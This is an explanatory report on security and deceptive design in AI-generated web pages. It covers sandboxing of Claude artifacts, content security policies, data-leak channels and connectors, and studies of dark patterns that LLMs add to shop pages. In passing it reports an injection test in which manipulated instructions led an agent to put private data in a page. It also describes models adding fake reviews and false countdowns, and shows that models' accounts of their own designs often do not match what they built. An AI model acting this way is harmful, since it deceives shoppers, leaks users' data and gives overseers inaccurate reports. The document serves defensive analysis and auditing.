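Asking for secure code seems to help. Andročec gave Claude Opus 4.8 six requests, each with and without a list of general security requirements at the end. The six applications generated without the list had 51 confirmed flaws, including all 13 that Andročec rated critical or high. The six generated with the list had 24. Andročec generated each application only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but the version with the list had fewer flaws in all six pairs.

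The code already in a project also affects whether generated code is secure. Sun and colleagues asked coding agents to write the same application in folders with different neighbouring applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was much larger when the agents filled a gap in an existing C or C++ program. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw 91% of the time when similar code in the program was secure, but only 42% when it was not.

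XSS was among the flaws that agents most often copied from neighbouring applications. If a shop owner asks for a new feature in the offer box, the agent could therefore add a second unsafe use of `innerHTML`. The owner would do better to have the greeting repaired first.

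## What the browser sandbox prevents and what it lets through

If nobody fixes the greeting in the offer box, the harm an attacker can do depends on where the page runs. On the shop's own website, the attacker's code could read the visitor's account details and send them anywhere. In a chat product's preview, it could do much less, because the browser isolates the artefact from other pages and limits its network access. Claude's artifacts have three layers of protection: a separate web origin, a sandboxed frame and a Content Security Policy (CSP).

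### Origins and frames

An origin is the combination of a protocol, host name and port, so `https://claude.ai` and `https://example.com` are different origins. A script can read pages and stored data from its own origin, but the browser stops it from reading another origin's. If an artifact ran as part of claude.ai, its script could read the user's conversations.

Anthropic serves artifacts from a different domain than the chat. Pluto Security, a security vendor that tested them in August 2026, found that each web artifact had its own host name under `claudeusercontent.com`. Artifacts can't read each other's data or the chat.

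The chat displays the artifact in a frame, an HTML element that shows one page inside another. The frame's `sandbox` attribute takes away most of what the inner page could normally do, and the outer page gives back only what it needs to:

```html
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts" src="https://a1b2.example.net/"></iframe>
```

The script in this frame can run, but it can't submit forms, open new windows, start downloads or send the whole browser tab to another address. In *How Anthropic built Artifacts* (2024), Willison quotes Anthropic's staff as saying that the browser also runs the framed site in a separate operating-system process, which makes it harder for a malicious artifact to reach the memory of the user's Claude session.

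A product could also skip the separate address and hand the HTML straight to the frame. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a page loaded this way inherits the environment of the page around it, whose rules are meant for the chat, not the artefact. Apps in ChatGPT avoid this by using two frames. The outer one loads from a separate address, and the inner one holds the app.

### A policy, rule by rule

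The frame controls what the page can do to the browser, and the CSP controls where its code and data can come from and go. Pluto published most of the policy it found on Claude's artifacts:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'self'` | Images, fonts and anything else without its own rule must come from the artifact's origin |
| `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' 'unsafe-eval' blob:` | Scripts may come from that origin or from the page itself, and may run text as code |
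| `connect-src 'self'` | The script can send requests only to the artifact's origin |
| `form-action 'self'` | Forms can send their contents only to the artifact's origin |
| `object-src 'none'` | The page can't load plug-in content |
| `webrtc 'block'` | The page can't open a direct connection to another browser |
| `frame-ancestors 'self' https://claude.ai https://*.claude.ai` | Other websites can't display the artifact in a frame |

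Many websites use a CSP to prevent cross-site scripting by making the browser ignore any script written directly in the page. This would also block an artefact whose own script is in the page, so its policy has to include `'unsafe-inline'`, and the browser will then run an attacker's inline code too. That code could alter the page, but the policy's other rules make it hard for the code to send what it reads to the attacker.

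Products have more choice about whether to allow text to run as code. If a product left out `'unsafe-eval'`, the browser would refuse to run `eval`, and an auditor reading the script would have one less risk to consider, but some libraries would stop working.

Pluto tested the network rules with an artifact that tried to contact Pluto's own server in five ways: ordinary requests through `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, a WebSocket (which keeps a connection open), an image loaded from the server, and `sendBeacon` (which websites use to send small usage reports). The browser blocked all five, and the server received nothing. This direct test is better evidence than the text of the policy, but it covers only those five channels.

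By November 2026 the rules were somewhat looser. According to Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts*, pages made with its coding tool, Claude Code, can load fonts from Google Fonts and scripts from five public JavaScript library hosts. The policy still blocks all external images, and a page's scripts can send requests only to the artifact's own origin and the Google Fonts hosts.

Two of the five script hosts, unpkg and jsDelivr, distribute packages that anyone can publish. An artifact can therefore run code that isn't in its file, and an auditor would have to read that code as well. Data can also leave through an allowed address. In *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”*, Willison describes several AI products that leaked private data through domains their policies allowed.

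### Whether a script can remove its policy

A server usually sends the policy separately from the page, so the page's script can't alter it. A developer who has no separate domain for artefacts can instead put the policy in a `<meta>` tag in the HTML. The tag is part of the DOM, which the script can alter.

Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested whether scripts in a sandboxed frame could escape a content security policy set by a meta tag. The tests, run in Firefox and in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, covered removing the tag, changing it, replacing the whole document, and moving the frame to a `data:` address, which contains a page's content instead of its location. The policy stayed in force every time, because the browser applies it on first reading the tag and keeps it even if the tag is removed. The tag therefore has to come before any code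 the developer doesn't trust.

Sandbox rules set in a `<meta>` tag can't replace the frame's `sandbox` attribute. A browser test on Searchfox, a source code search site, checks that browsers ignore such rules.

Although a script can't remove a content security policy (CSP), a user can loosen it. In *CSP Allow-list Experiment* (Willison, 2026), the preview detects a blocked request and asks the user whether to allow that address. If the user agrees, the preview adds the address to the policy and reloads. This is convenient for someone who understands why a weather widget needs to contact a weather service, but someone who doesn't recognise the address may agree just to make the page work.

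### Other products allow more

A preview described as a sandbox can still let the page send data out. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT and how do I use it?* stated in June 2026 that canvas, an editing window in ChatGPT, ran HTML and React code in a sandbox but let it make external network requests. Administrators of enterprise accounts could control these requests in settings.

Willison found in December 2024 that a canvas page could contact any server that sent the right CORS headers. A server uses these headers to let pages from other origins read its replies. They protect the server but not the user, because anyone collecting stolen data can configure their own server to accept it. ChatGPT may now ask for permission before a preview connects to anything outside, which gives the user more control.

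### Connections the user has approved

The restrictions on Claude's artifacts originally ruled out many useful pages. In 2024, for instance, an artifact couldn't analyse an image with a language model, because the policy blocked the request. Anthropic has since let artifacts call Claude, store data, offer file downloads and use connectors, which link them to services such as Slack and Google Calendar.

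Connectors don't require a looser policy, because the artifact never contacts the service itself:

1. The artifact's script sends a message to the claude.ai page around its frame.
2. If the artifact's author declared the connector when publishing, claude.ai asks the viewer for permission.
3. claude.ai contacts the service through the viewer's account and passes the reply back to the artifact.

The artifact never receives a password or access token. When a colleague of Pluto's researchers opened an artifact that used Google Calendar, without having connected a calendar, the page offered to connect one and did not show the artifact author's appointments. Pluto found no way around this arrangement.

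The sandbox protects the author's account better than the viewer's. According to Anthropic, an artifact can include controls that post a message or update an issue through the account of whoever selects them. Suppose an author labels a button "Refresh" but scripts it to post to the viewer's Slack channel. The origin, the frame and the CSP will not stop the message if the viewer has approved Slack, because none of them checks whether a button's action matches its label.

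Some of Anthropic's rules reduce this risk. Before using an artifact for the first time, the viewer sees which apps and tools it will use and can turn off individual tools. Artifacts can't use any connector tool that needs approval for each action. But Anthropic notes that the viewer's choice carries over to later uses of the artifact, so there may be no prompt when the viewer presses the button. An author can also publish a new version at the same address, so an auditor should check whether the old approval covers the new code.

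Approved connections can move data too. An artifact with access to both a calendar and Slack could copy appointments into a channel, even though `connect-src` blocks all its direct requests. One with shared storage could save a viewer's entries where other people can read them.

When Pluto ran its tests, authors couldn't make an artifact with connectors public. They can now share one through a public link, but the connectors don't work for visitors who aren't signed in or are outside the author's organisation. Artifacts that connect to other websites can't use public links at all, according to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, which also advises people to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender.

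### Publishing without inspection

Pluto also examined what Anthropic's servers check when Claude Code publishes a page. The servers rejected requests with unrecognised fields, and no field let an agent make the page public.

Pluto replaced a page's HTML on its way to the server, and the server published the replacement unchecked. Pluto also found that manipulated instructions could lead an agent to put private data in a page.

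In Claude Code, Anthropic's rules about page content are part of the model's instructions. They forbid, among other things, pages that impersonate a real organisation, fake receipts or reviews presented as genuine, and forms that collect passwords under false pretences. Pluto reported that models usually follow these rules and that more capable models do so more reliably. If a model breaks a rule, no later check stops the page.

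A page may go online before a person has seen it. By November 2026, Claude Code could publish a new artifact in response to a typed request without asking for confirmation, unless the page used connectors. A new artifact is private, so the author can still inspect it before sharing it. People outside the author's organisation who open a public link see the content labelled as user-generated and unverified.

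Automatic inspection could catch some problems, such as a secret key in the script or a password field on a page that doesn't need one. It would be much less useful for detecting a false invoice, because that would require information about whether the buyer had ordered anything.

### What isolation leaves untouched

The sandbox affects only one of the offer box's four faults, the name inserted as HTML. The wrong total, the restarting countdown and the late fee don't involve another website or another page's data, so the browser doesn't block them.

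The sandbox also doesn't stop a page from displaying a report of an outage that never happened, or a warning that visitors must phone a number before their account closes. It partly protects against a false login form. Under the policy Pluto tested, the form couldn't send a password to an outside server, but the page could still display instructions to email the password to someone. A page on a well-known company's domain may also seem more trustworthy than it is.

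OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns administrators about "misleading widget UIs that could encourage unsafe user actions" in third-party ChatGPT apps, even though these apps have network restrictions and a CSP by default. OpenAI also requires each app to identify its developer, which helps people decide whom to trust but doesn't stop an app from showing a false deadline.

### When the code moves to an ordinary website

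The shop owner will probably want the offer box on the shop's own site. Claude can export designs as standalone HTML, and users can copy the code of older artifacts. Either way, the script loses the sandbox's protection, because Anthropic's website provided the separate origin, the frame and the policy.

The same line of JavaScript becomes much more dangerous if the owner copies the code from the preview into a shop page that has no restrictions of its own, because the script then runs with the shop's origin. Code that an attacker inserts into the visitor's name could read other pages of the shop as that visitor, place an order, or send the visitor's address to an outside server.

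Connectors, calls to Claude and data storage will also stop working, because they depend on messages to the claude.ai page that surrounds the artifact, and the shop's page doesn't handle those messages. A developer who replaces these features in a hurry might put a secret key in the script.

The owner can restore much of the isolation by keeping the offer box in a separate file and displaying it in a sandboxed frame, with this tag at the top of the file:

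```html
<meta http-equiv="Content-Security-Policy"
  content="default-src 'none'; script-src 'unsafe-inline'; form-action 'none'">
```

The box's own script can run, but it can't load anything or send requests. The frame could still navigate to another address with data included in the URL, so the shop's main page also needs a policy that limits where its frames can go.

This isolation would break the greeting, which would address every visitor as "you" because the visitor's name is in the main page's address and the frame has its own address. A working Checkout button would have to send a message to the main page, and the owner would need to decide which messages that page accepts.

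For artifacts made in a chat before 16 September 2026, the owner has an easier option. Anthropic provides code that displays a published artifact on other websites, and the owner can list which sites may use it.

### Letting the model choose from prebuilt components

A product can avoid many of these problems by not running code from the model at all. A2UI (2025) is an open standard for this approach. The model sends a description of the interface in JSON, a plain data format, and the product draws it with components that its developers have already written. Part of the offer box might look like this:

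```json
{
  "version": "v1.0",
  "updateComponents": {
    "surfaceId": "offer",
    "components": [
      { "id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["deadline", "total"] },
      { "id": "deadline", "component": "Text", "text": "Offer ends in 10 minutes" },
      { "id": "total", "component": "Text", "text": { "@path": "/total" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

`Column` and `Text` come from the catalogue of components that the model may use. The last line takes the total from the page's data. The model can't add a script, and a visitor's name would appear as ordinary text if the developers wrote the `Text` component properly.

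The catalogue can also contain functions, with limits on when they run. For example, the function that opens a web address works only after the user takes an action such as pressing a button. If the model tries to call it directly, the product must refuse. These details come from version 1.0 of the standard, which is still a release candidate. According to A2UI, the version for production use is 0.9.1.

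The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP App is an interface that a tool's developer has written in advance, so the model chooses the tool but does not write the page. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) lists Claude and ChatGPT among the products that support these apps.

An MCP App can contain JavaScript, so it still needs a sandboxed frame. The chat product can review the app's HTML before displaying it, record the messages the app sends, and ask the user to approve any tool the app tries to use. According to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*, the developer must list every outside address the app needs, in one list for network requests and another for scripts, styles, images and fonts. The product uses these lists to set the CSP.

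Prebuilt code is easier to audit because a tester can examine it once for everyone who uses it, at least until the developer changes it. A shop could write a cart component that always recalculates the total, and the Remove fault would disappear from every page that used it, but a mistake in the component would affect all those pages.

The main loss is flexibility, because a model can't build a new simulation of a drone in the wind from a catalogue of only text, buttons and charts. A2UI's *Build delightful, fast, reliable agentic experiences* presents ready-made widgets, screens assembled from components, and generated code as a range of options, and a product can offer more than one. Developers can also add a component that contains a frame for other code, but they must then secure that frame themselves.

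Components don't prevent false content either. The deadline in the example is false if the shop has no plan to end the offer, and the product would still display it without an error. A shop could provide a countdown component that accepts only end times from its own records, but the model could still write a false deadline in a `Text` component.

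## Deceptive designs found in generated shop pages

How much a false deadline matters depends partly on how often models write one. Two research teams looked for deceptive designs in generated shop pages, and both found many. One team had people ask ChatGPT for complete pages with working scripts, while the other had models write individual parts, such as banners and sign-up forms, using only HTML and CSS.

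### Five strategies

The main results of both teams use a classification from *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* by Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024). It merges 262 patterns from lists by researchers, regulators and Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term "dark pattern". At the top are five strategies:

| Strategy | What the design does | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Makes the choice the shop prefers stand out | A bright "Keep membership" button beside a faint link for cancelling |
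| Forced action | Makes users do something extra, or give personal data, to get what they came for | A checkout that requires an account |
| Social engineering | Exploits users' biases or their wish to do what others do | A message that only two lamps are left |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays important information | A newsletter sign-up, already ticked, inside a delivery form |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A membership that customers can cancel only by phone |

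Each strategy covers narrower types. For example, social engineering includes urgency, which includes countdown timers, so the restarting clock in the offer box is social engineering. The fee that the box discloses late is a form of sneaking.

Gray and colleagues define dark patterns by their effect on a user's ability to make free and informed choices, regardless of what the designer intended. This definition suits generated pages because a model may copy a trick from other shops without the shop's owner requesting or noticing it.

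### Neutral requests to ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use the free version of ChatGPT to make pages for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each page was a working file with HTML, CSS and JavaScript. After the first version, participants asked for changes twice, either to sell more of the shop's own shoe or to get more people to sign up.

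The researchers accepted only neutral requests so that the design decisions would come from ChatGPT. A request could state a business goal but couldn't mention a design element such as a button, ask for an operation such as enlarging something, or use a word like "force". They collected 50 submissions and kept 20, rejecting the others for breaking these rules or problems such as missing files.

Only six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive design. All 20 final versions did, with an average of five types per page and a maximum of nine. The catalogues averaged six and the sign-up pages three. These were some of the types:

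| Type | First versions | Final versions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, possibly fake | 0 | 18 |
| Visual prominence | 4 | 17 |
| Testimonials | 0 | 11 |
| Limited-time message | 0 | 11 |
| Low-stock message | 0 | 7 |
| Sign-up disguised as part of another task | 0 | 4 |
| Countdown timer | 0 | 2 |

The requests for more sales and sign-ups probably caused most of the increase. The study can't rule out that each revision adds more of these elements regardless of its goal, because no participant asked for two revisions without a business goal.

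The average of five also depends on which designs count as deceptive. Krauß and colleagues added four types to the classification, including discounts and placing the shop's own shoe first. These account for 30 of the 101 cases in the final versions, and without them the average would be about 3.6. The shop was invented, so nobody could check whether a discount was real, and an owner could make it real by charging the lower price. The invented customer reviews are harder to defend, because they would be false on any real site until the owner replaced them.

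ChatGPT's replies made the purpose of the changes clear. One recommended a scarcity message to "push customers to make a quicker decision". But ChatGPT almost never warned participants that a design might mislead people. Sixteen of the 20 conversations contained no relevant remark, and three others contained hints, such as a suggestion to replace the reviews with real feedback if available. The closest thing to a warning was advice to handle a ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions", which is a concern about the shop's reputation.

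Most participants didn't object either. Seventeen were satisfied or very satisfied with their page, and when the researchers asked about its morality, only four raised concerns, such as fake reviews. Seventeen also thought that the person who had made the page with ChatGPT was responsible for its effects. They may have taken the question less seriously because the shop didn't exist.

To check other models, the researchers gave five participants' requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's final pages had zero to two types of deceptive design, and Claude's had two to six. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, which probably lowered its count. Claude gave the only explicit warning about ethics and the law, in one of its five conversations. All the models in the study date from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models.

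### How the researchers examined the scripts

These pages had scripts, so the study could in principle have revealed deception that depends on how a page behaves. Three of the researchers examined 40 files, the first and final version from each participant. They met online, with one sharing a screen, and discussed each label until they agreed.

The draft submitted for peer review doesn't specify whether the researchers ran the pages, read the scripts or did both. Either method could have revealed the behaviour they found, such as a banner that moved up and down, a discount badge that changed position with the mouse, and a prompt that appeared when a visitor seemed about to close the page. They did read the comments in the code when they looked for warnings.

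The draft describes no procedure for pressing every button, reloading a page or waiting for a countdown to end. None of the 16 types of deceptive design it reports is a late fee like the one in the offer box. Perhaps no page had one or nobody triggered it. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT put deceptive designs into working pages, but it wasn't a systematic test of what the scripts did.

### An audit of 1,080 components

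*Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used fixed prompts instead of participants, so that every model received the same requests. Its first version covered 13 kinds of shop component, such as a search bar, a cart and a discount offer. Four models produced 312 components. Three designers labelled screenshots of these and found at least one deceptive design in 37% of the components.

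An expanded version, presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, used different models and 15 kinds of component. Each of the four models made each kind six times for each of three goals. Of the resulting 1,080 components, 55.8% had at least one deceptive design.

One set of instructions asked the model to serve the business, for example by increasing order size. Another asked for an easy-to-use design, and the baseline instructions gave no goal.

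| Goal in the instructions | Deceptive, 2025 version | Deceptive, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users' interests | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| None | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| Business interests | 40.4% | 68.3% |

In the 2025 version, the differences between goals were small enough to be chance. In the 2026 version, business goals raised the share by almost 16 percentage points, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 studies if the goal made no difference (p < 0.0001). Usability goals lowered the share, but that reduction could be chance (p = 0.12). An owner who mentions sales in a request may therefore get a more deceptive page, and a general request for good usability might not prevent it.

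The baseline was also higher in the 2026 version, but this doesn't mean newer models are more deceptive, because Chen and colleagues changed the models, components and classification, and gave the annotators more information about each design.

The kind of component mattered even more than the goal. Banners advertising deals were the most likely to contain a deceptive design, followed by membership sign-ups, while search bars were the least likely. Results were similar in the 2025 version, where 92% of newsletter sign-ups contained deceptive designs but search bars and order tracking rarely or never did. The overall 55.8% is therefore an average for the 15 kinds of component the researchers chose, and including more banners would have raised it. The researchers suggest that AI products warn users when generating the riskiest kinds and provide a checklist for each. The checklist for banners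 could cover countdowns and missing prices.

DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest share, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. The last two were designed for complex reasoning, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may make a model better at deceptive design. Four models are too few to establish this, and neither Grok 3 Beta nor Gemini 2.5 Pro differed significantly from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

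Every final page from ChatGPT contained deceptive designs. This result is less different from 55.8% than it looks, because a page has many components and counts as deceptive if any one of them is. If each of five components independently had a 52.5% chance of containing a deceptive design, about 98% of pages would have at least one.

### Why the audit left out JavaScript

Chen and colleagues excluded JavaScript to make the annotation feasible. A person can label a static component fairly quickly, but may have to try each control, wait and reload to label one with a script. At ten minutes per component, labelling all 1,080 would take each annotator 180 hours.

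The exclusion affects what a label means. In the 2025 version, the designers found countdown timers in ten components. A timer made only of HTML and CSS is normally just a set of digits, so the designers could see that it was meant to create urgency but not what would happen when it ran out. They might also have labelled the clock in the offer box deceptive, but only because of its appearance.

In the 2026 version, the researchers partly made up for the missing scripts by asking each model three questions about the reasons for its design choices and what should trigger each element. The annotators used both the answers and the component itself. According to Chen and colleagues, the answers revealed many deceptive designs that weren't apparent from the code alone, including planned interactions in components that looked harmless.

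### A model's account of its own design

A rationale is a model's description of a design, and the page may not match it. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, tested how well such descriptions match the result. They gave 24 tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and v0, and allowed HTML, CSS and JavaScript. From the explanation that came with each of the 120 interfaces, they extracted every statement specific enough to check, such as a promise of tabs that work from the keyboard. Two evaluators then compared each statement with the interface:

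score = (F + 0.5 × P) / N

F is the number of statements the tool fully implemented, P the number it partly implemented, and N the total. If a tool fully implemented six of an explanation's ten statements and partly implemented three, the score would be (6 + 1.5) / 10, or 0.75. The average across all the tools was also 0.75.

Scores averaged 0.66 on tasks about how an interface behaves and 0.81 on tasks about styling. On the behaviour tasks, Claude scored 0.85 and Firebase Studio 0.43. Explanations were therefore least reliable about behaviour, which is what Chen and colleagues needed them for.

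Like the alignment score Peng and colleagues use, this score doesn't penalise omissions. If a description of the offer box was accurate but left out the fee, it would still score a perfect 1.

A model's rationale is even weaker evidence of how a component behaves when the component has no script. Suppose the rationale describes a discount offer that opens when the visitor tries to leave. HTML and CSS can't make that happen, so the annotators would be judging a plan that a script added later might not follow.

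The instructions can influence the rationale as well as the design. A model asked to increase orders may write that an orange button drives sales, while a model without that goal may write that the same button is easy to see. If annotators read the rationales, they might label the identical buttons differently. Some of the effect of business goals could therefore come from the wording of the rationales. Labelling the same components with and without their rationales would show how much.

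The rationales are still useful evidence of what a model associates with a successful shop. If a rationale says that a message should rush the customer, a reviewer knows to check that message on the running page. Reviewers still have to check pages whose rationales don't mention any tricks.

### Labels that people could dispute

Some of the labels would be disputed even with perfect evidence of behaviour. In the 2025 version, the designers counted bright or green "Add to Cart" buttons, a red price that suggested a sale, and a 10% discount for joining a membership scheme. Many shoppers would call these ordinary marketing. The 2026 version often found "colour psychology", the use of colour to encourage an action. It acknowledges that some labels depend on personal interpretation.

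The annotators mostly agreed with one another, averaging 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect in a follow-up study on prompts that also used rationales. This suggests that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show whether a feature they agreed on, such as a bright button, misled anyone.

*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a stricter definition. A design is a dark pattern only if it lacks something that the standard version of the same feature provides and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. A cart that doesn't let customers remove items would qualify, but a green button that adds an item to the cart would not. The designers found three such carts in the 2025 version. However, the definition doesn't separate tricks from mistakes, so the Remove fault in the offer box would count as a dark pattern if the shop charged the old total.

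A stricter definition of deceptive design would probably reduce the main effect, which is the increase under business goals. Business goals added 210 deceptive designs to the baseline count of 294, and 175 of the 210 were interface interference, a strategy that includes colour and prominence as well as more serious problems such as hidden information. Business goals also added 31 cases of social engineering, so the effect doesn't depend on colour alone.

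Testing components one at a time both overcounts and undercounts deceptive designs. In the 2025 version, the designers labelled 24 sign-up forms deceptive because the forms didn't present terms or a privacy policy, which a real site might display next to the form. They also labelled 41 pop-ups and similar components that had no close button, though some real pop-ups close when the visitor clicks outside them, which usually requires a script. Chen and colleagues found none of the customer endorsements that Krauß and colleagues found on 11 complete pages, probably because a testimonial has little use in an isolated component.

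### Instructions meant to reduce deception

Since asking for good usability had little effect, Chen and colleagues tried three more specific instructions. The first was to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. The second listed six rules based on the five strategies, such as not hiding important information. The third listed twelve rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent and helping users feel calm.

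The researchers tested these instructions on six kinds of component, using the two models that had produced the most and the fewest deceptive designs. Each model made 36 components with each instruction, and the researchers compared them with matching components from the main audit.

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 54.2% |
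| Usability goals | 19 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 17 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48.6% |
| Six rules against deception | 16 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules on human values | 11 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 38.9% |

The instruction about values had the lowest rate of deceptive designs, 38.9% compared with 54.2% at baseline, but the differences among the five rows could be chance (p = 0.21). With only 72 components in each row, the results are compatible with this instruction doing anything from reducing the rate by about 31 percentage points to increasing it by about one.

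The entire reduction from the baseline to the values instruction came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's didn't change. An instruction that works for one model may therefore do nothing for another, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses.

Some changes were visible in the interface, such as "View Details" instead of "Buy Now" in one design, and calmer colours and less clutter in others. But the instruction could also have changed the rationales. A model given twelve rules about trust and consent is likely to describe its design in those terms, and the annotators may then have found less to object to. Another problem is that the six rules paraphrase the categories the annotators used. A model could avoid everything on that list and still deceive users in a way the list doesn't cover.

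These instructions are easy to add, so a cautious company might use them anyway. To know whether they protect customers, the company would need a larger study that includes scripts and leaves rationales out of the scoring.

### Comparison with shops that people made

Chen and colleagues also compared their 1,080 components with the results of a 2019 survey by Mathur and colleagues, who used an automated crawler to look for deceptive designs on about 11,000 shopping websites. The generated components had relatively more interface interference and forced action, and less social engineering. Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely more on attention-grabbing elements than human designers do, who use them more selectively.

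The two studies are only loosely comparable because they counted different things. Mathur and colleagues found deceptive designs on at least 11.1% of the websites they examined. That figure can't be compared directly with the audit's 55.8% of components, because a website contains many components and the audit deliberately included some of the riskiest kinds. The studies also used different categories, so the researchers had to translate the older results into the five strategies.

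Detection methods may explain much of the difference. The crawler relied on text, so it was better suited to finding messages such as "Only 2 left" than a button that is brighter than its neighbour. Annotators who look at a component and read the reasons for its colours will notice the button. Even if human designers and models used the same tricks, the crawler would tend to find more social engineering and the annotators more interface interference, as Chen and colleagues reported. A fairer test would have the same people label human-made and generated banners without knowing which were which.

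## Detecting deceptive behaviour on live websites

A false deadline is easier to prove on a live website than in a screenshot, because a tester can wait for the deadline to pass. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) tested hundreds of countdowns on shopping sites this way in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Later researchers used browser agents for similar work. These agents handle unfamiliar pages better, but the designs they are looking for can mislead them.

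### A crawler that goes shopping

Mathur and colleagues started with 361,102 popular websites. Software classified 46,569 of them as shops, of which 19,455 were in English. A first crawler then looked for product pages. It ranked the links on each page by how likely they were to lead to a product, followed the best one, and accepted the new page if it had a button such as "Add to cart". It left a shop after 100 addresses or 15 minutes. It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 websites.

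A second crawler simulated a customer by choosing a size or colour, adding the product to the cart, opening the cart and going on to the checkout, but it never paid. It saved the page's source, its network traffic and a screenshot of each change. It also used a library to monitor the DOM, so it could save the text of messages that appeared for only a few seconds.

This crawler reached the checkout from 66 of 100 sampled product pages. That may help explain why the researchers found only five cases of hidden costs, which shops tend to reveal at the last step. The researchers would also have had difficulty detecting the fee in the offer box, because they replaced every number with a placeholder before grouping similar texts. Totals of $42.00 and $46.99 would therefore have looked the same, although a fee with its own label, such as "Care & Handling", would still stand out.

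The crawl produced about 13 million pieces of text. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million, which a program sorted into 10,277 groups. One researcher picked out 1,768 groups that might contain dark patterns, and the team checked these against the screenshots and the live sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 websites.

### How the researchers showed that messages were false

A countdown can put pressure on a customer and still be true. To find the false ones, the crawler returned to the sites every four hours for five days. The researchers used a different test for each kind of message:

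| Message | Found | Evidence that it was false | Shown to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | The clock restarted with the same offer, or the offer outlasted the clock | 157 (40%) |
| Activity message, such as "35 people added this item to cart" | 313 | The page's code invented the names or numbers, or the message was misleading | 29 (9%) |
| Low-stock message | 632 | The number fell on a repeating schedule or changed at random | 17 (3%) |

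To check countdowns, the researchers joined the screenshots from each site into a video and watched the clock. The clock in the offer box would fail this test because it would show almost ten minutes on every visit, with the same prices beside it. But some shops really do hold a cart for ten minutes for each new customer, and a crawler that arrives with a fresh browser would see a full clock there too. A tester could separate the two cases by keeping the browser's stored data and waiting for the clock to reach zero.

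The researchers checked the activity messages by reading the page's code, because an invented number can change on screen as plausibly as a real one. Some scripts randomly generated the number of people supposedly viewing a product, while others repeated a fixed list. The researchers didn't count a message as false if it came from the shop's server, since they couldn't see how the server had produced it. The 29 false messages are therefore a minimum, and many of the other 284 may also be false.

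The low-stock test had a larger gap because Mathur and colleagues ignored any site where the number stayed the same between visits, reasoning that it was unlikely to be deceptive. The test therefore excluded the simplest false message, a fixed "Only 2 left" in the HTML.

Many shops got their activity messages from outside suppliers. The researchers identified 22 of these suppliers, whose code was on 1,066 of the shops. Two suppliers openly advertised that their software could invent orders. An auditor can start with pages that contain a supplier's script, although the script alone doesn't prove that the messages are false.

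### A browser agent as auditor

Most online shops lead from a product to a cart to a checkout, so one crawler can handle thousands of them. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes a less predictable task for a browser agent. California's privacy law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. The researchers studied how 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, handle these requests on their websites.

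The researchers first examined a random sample of 100 sites by hand. A person in California followed each procedure up to the point of sending the request, while recording the screen and commenting aloud. Two annotators separately labelled 20 of the sites, but their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on another 20, and one of them labelled the remaining 60. The researchers tested the agent on the eight types of design that appeared at least 20 times.

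The agent combined GPT-5 with Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser. It followed the same steps as the person and saved screenshots, the page's HTML, a video and the model's written reasoning. It marked each type of design as "present" or "absent". If it marked one present, it also had to give the path to it, the element involved and an explanation, so that a reviewer could repeat the steps. The average cost was about $0.52 per site.

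Sun and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, each adding something to the one before:

| Instructions | Answers that were correct | Reported designs that were real | Real designs that the agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and definitions of the eight types | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus the role of a regulatory auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Plus examples of each type | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
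| Plus step-by-step reasoning for each example | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always answered "absent" would have scored about 63%. The figures imply that the right answer was "present" only about 37% of the time. Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it find more designs but also raise many more false alarms. Giving it examples helped far more, while the gain from adding the reasoning could be due to chance. The agent may do worse on other kinds of sites, because the researchers based many of the examples on the same 100 sites they used for the test, though they removed identifying details.

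With the best instructions, the results still varied greatly by type:

| Type of design | Reported designs that were real | Real designs that the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Important controls compete with more prominent elements | 84.0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary steps | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Barriers, such as a demand for government ID | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Links that lead somewhere unexpected | 94.1% | 76.2% |
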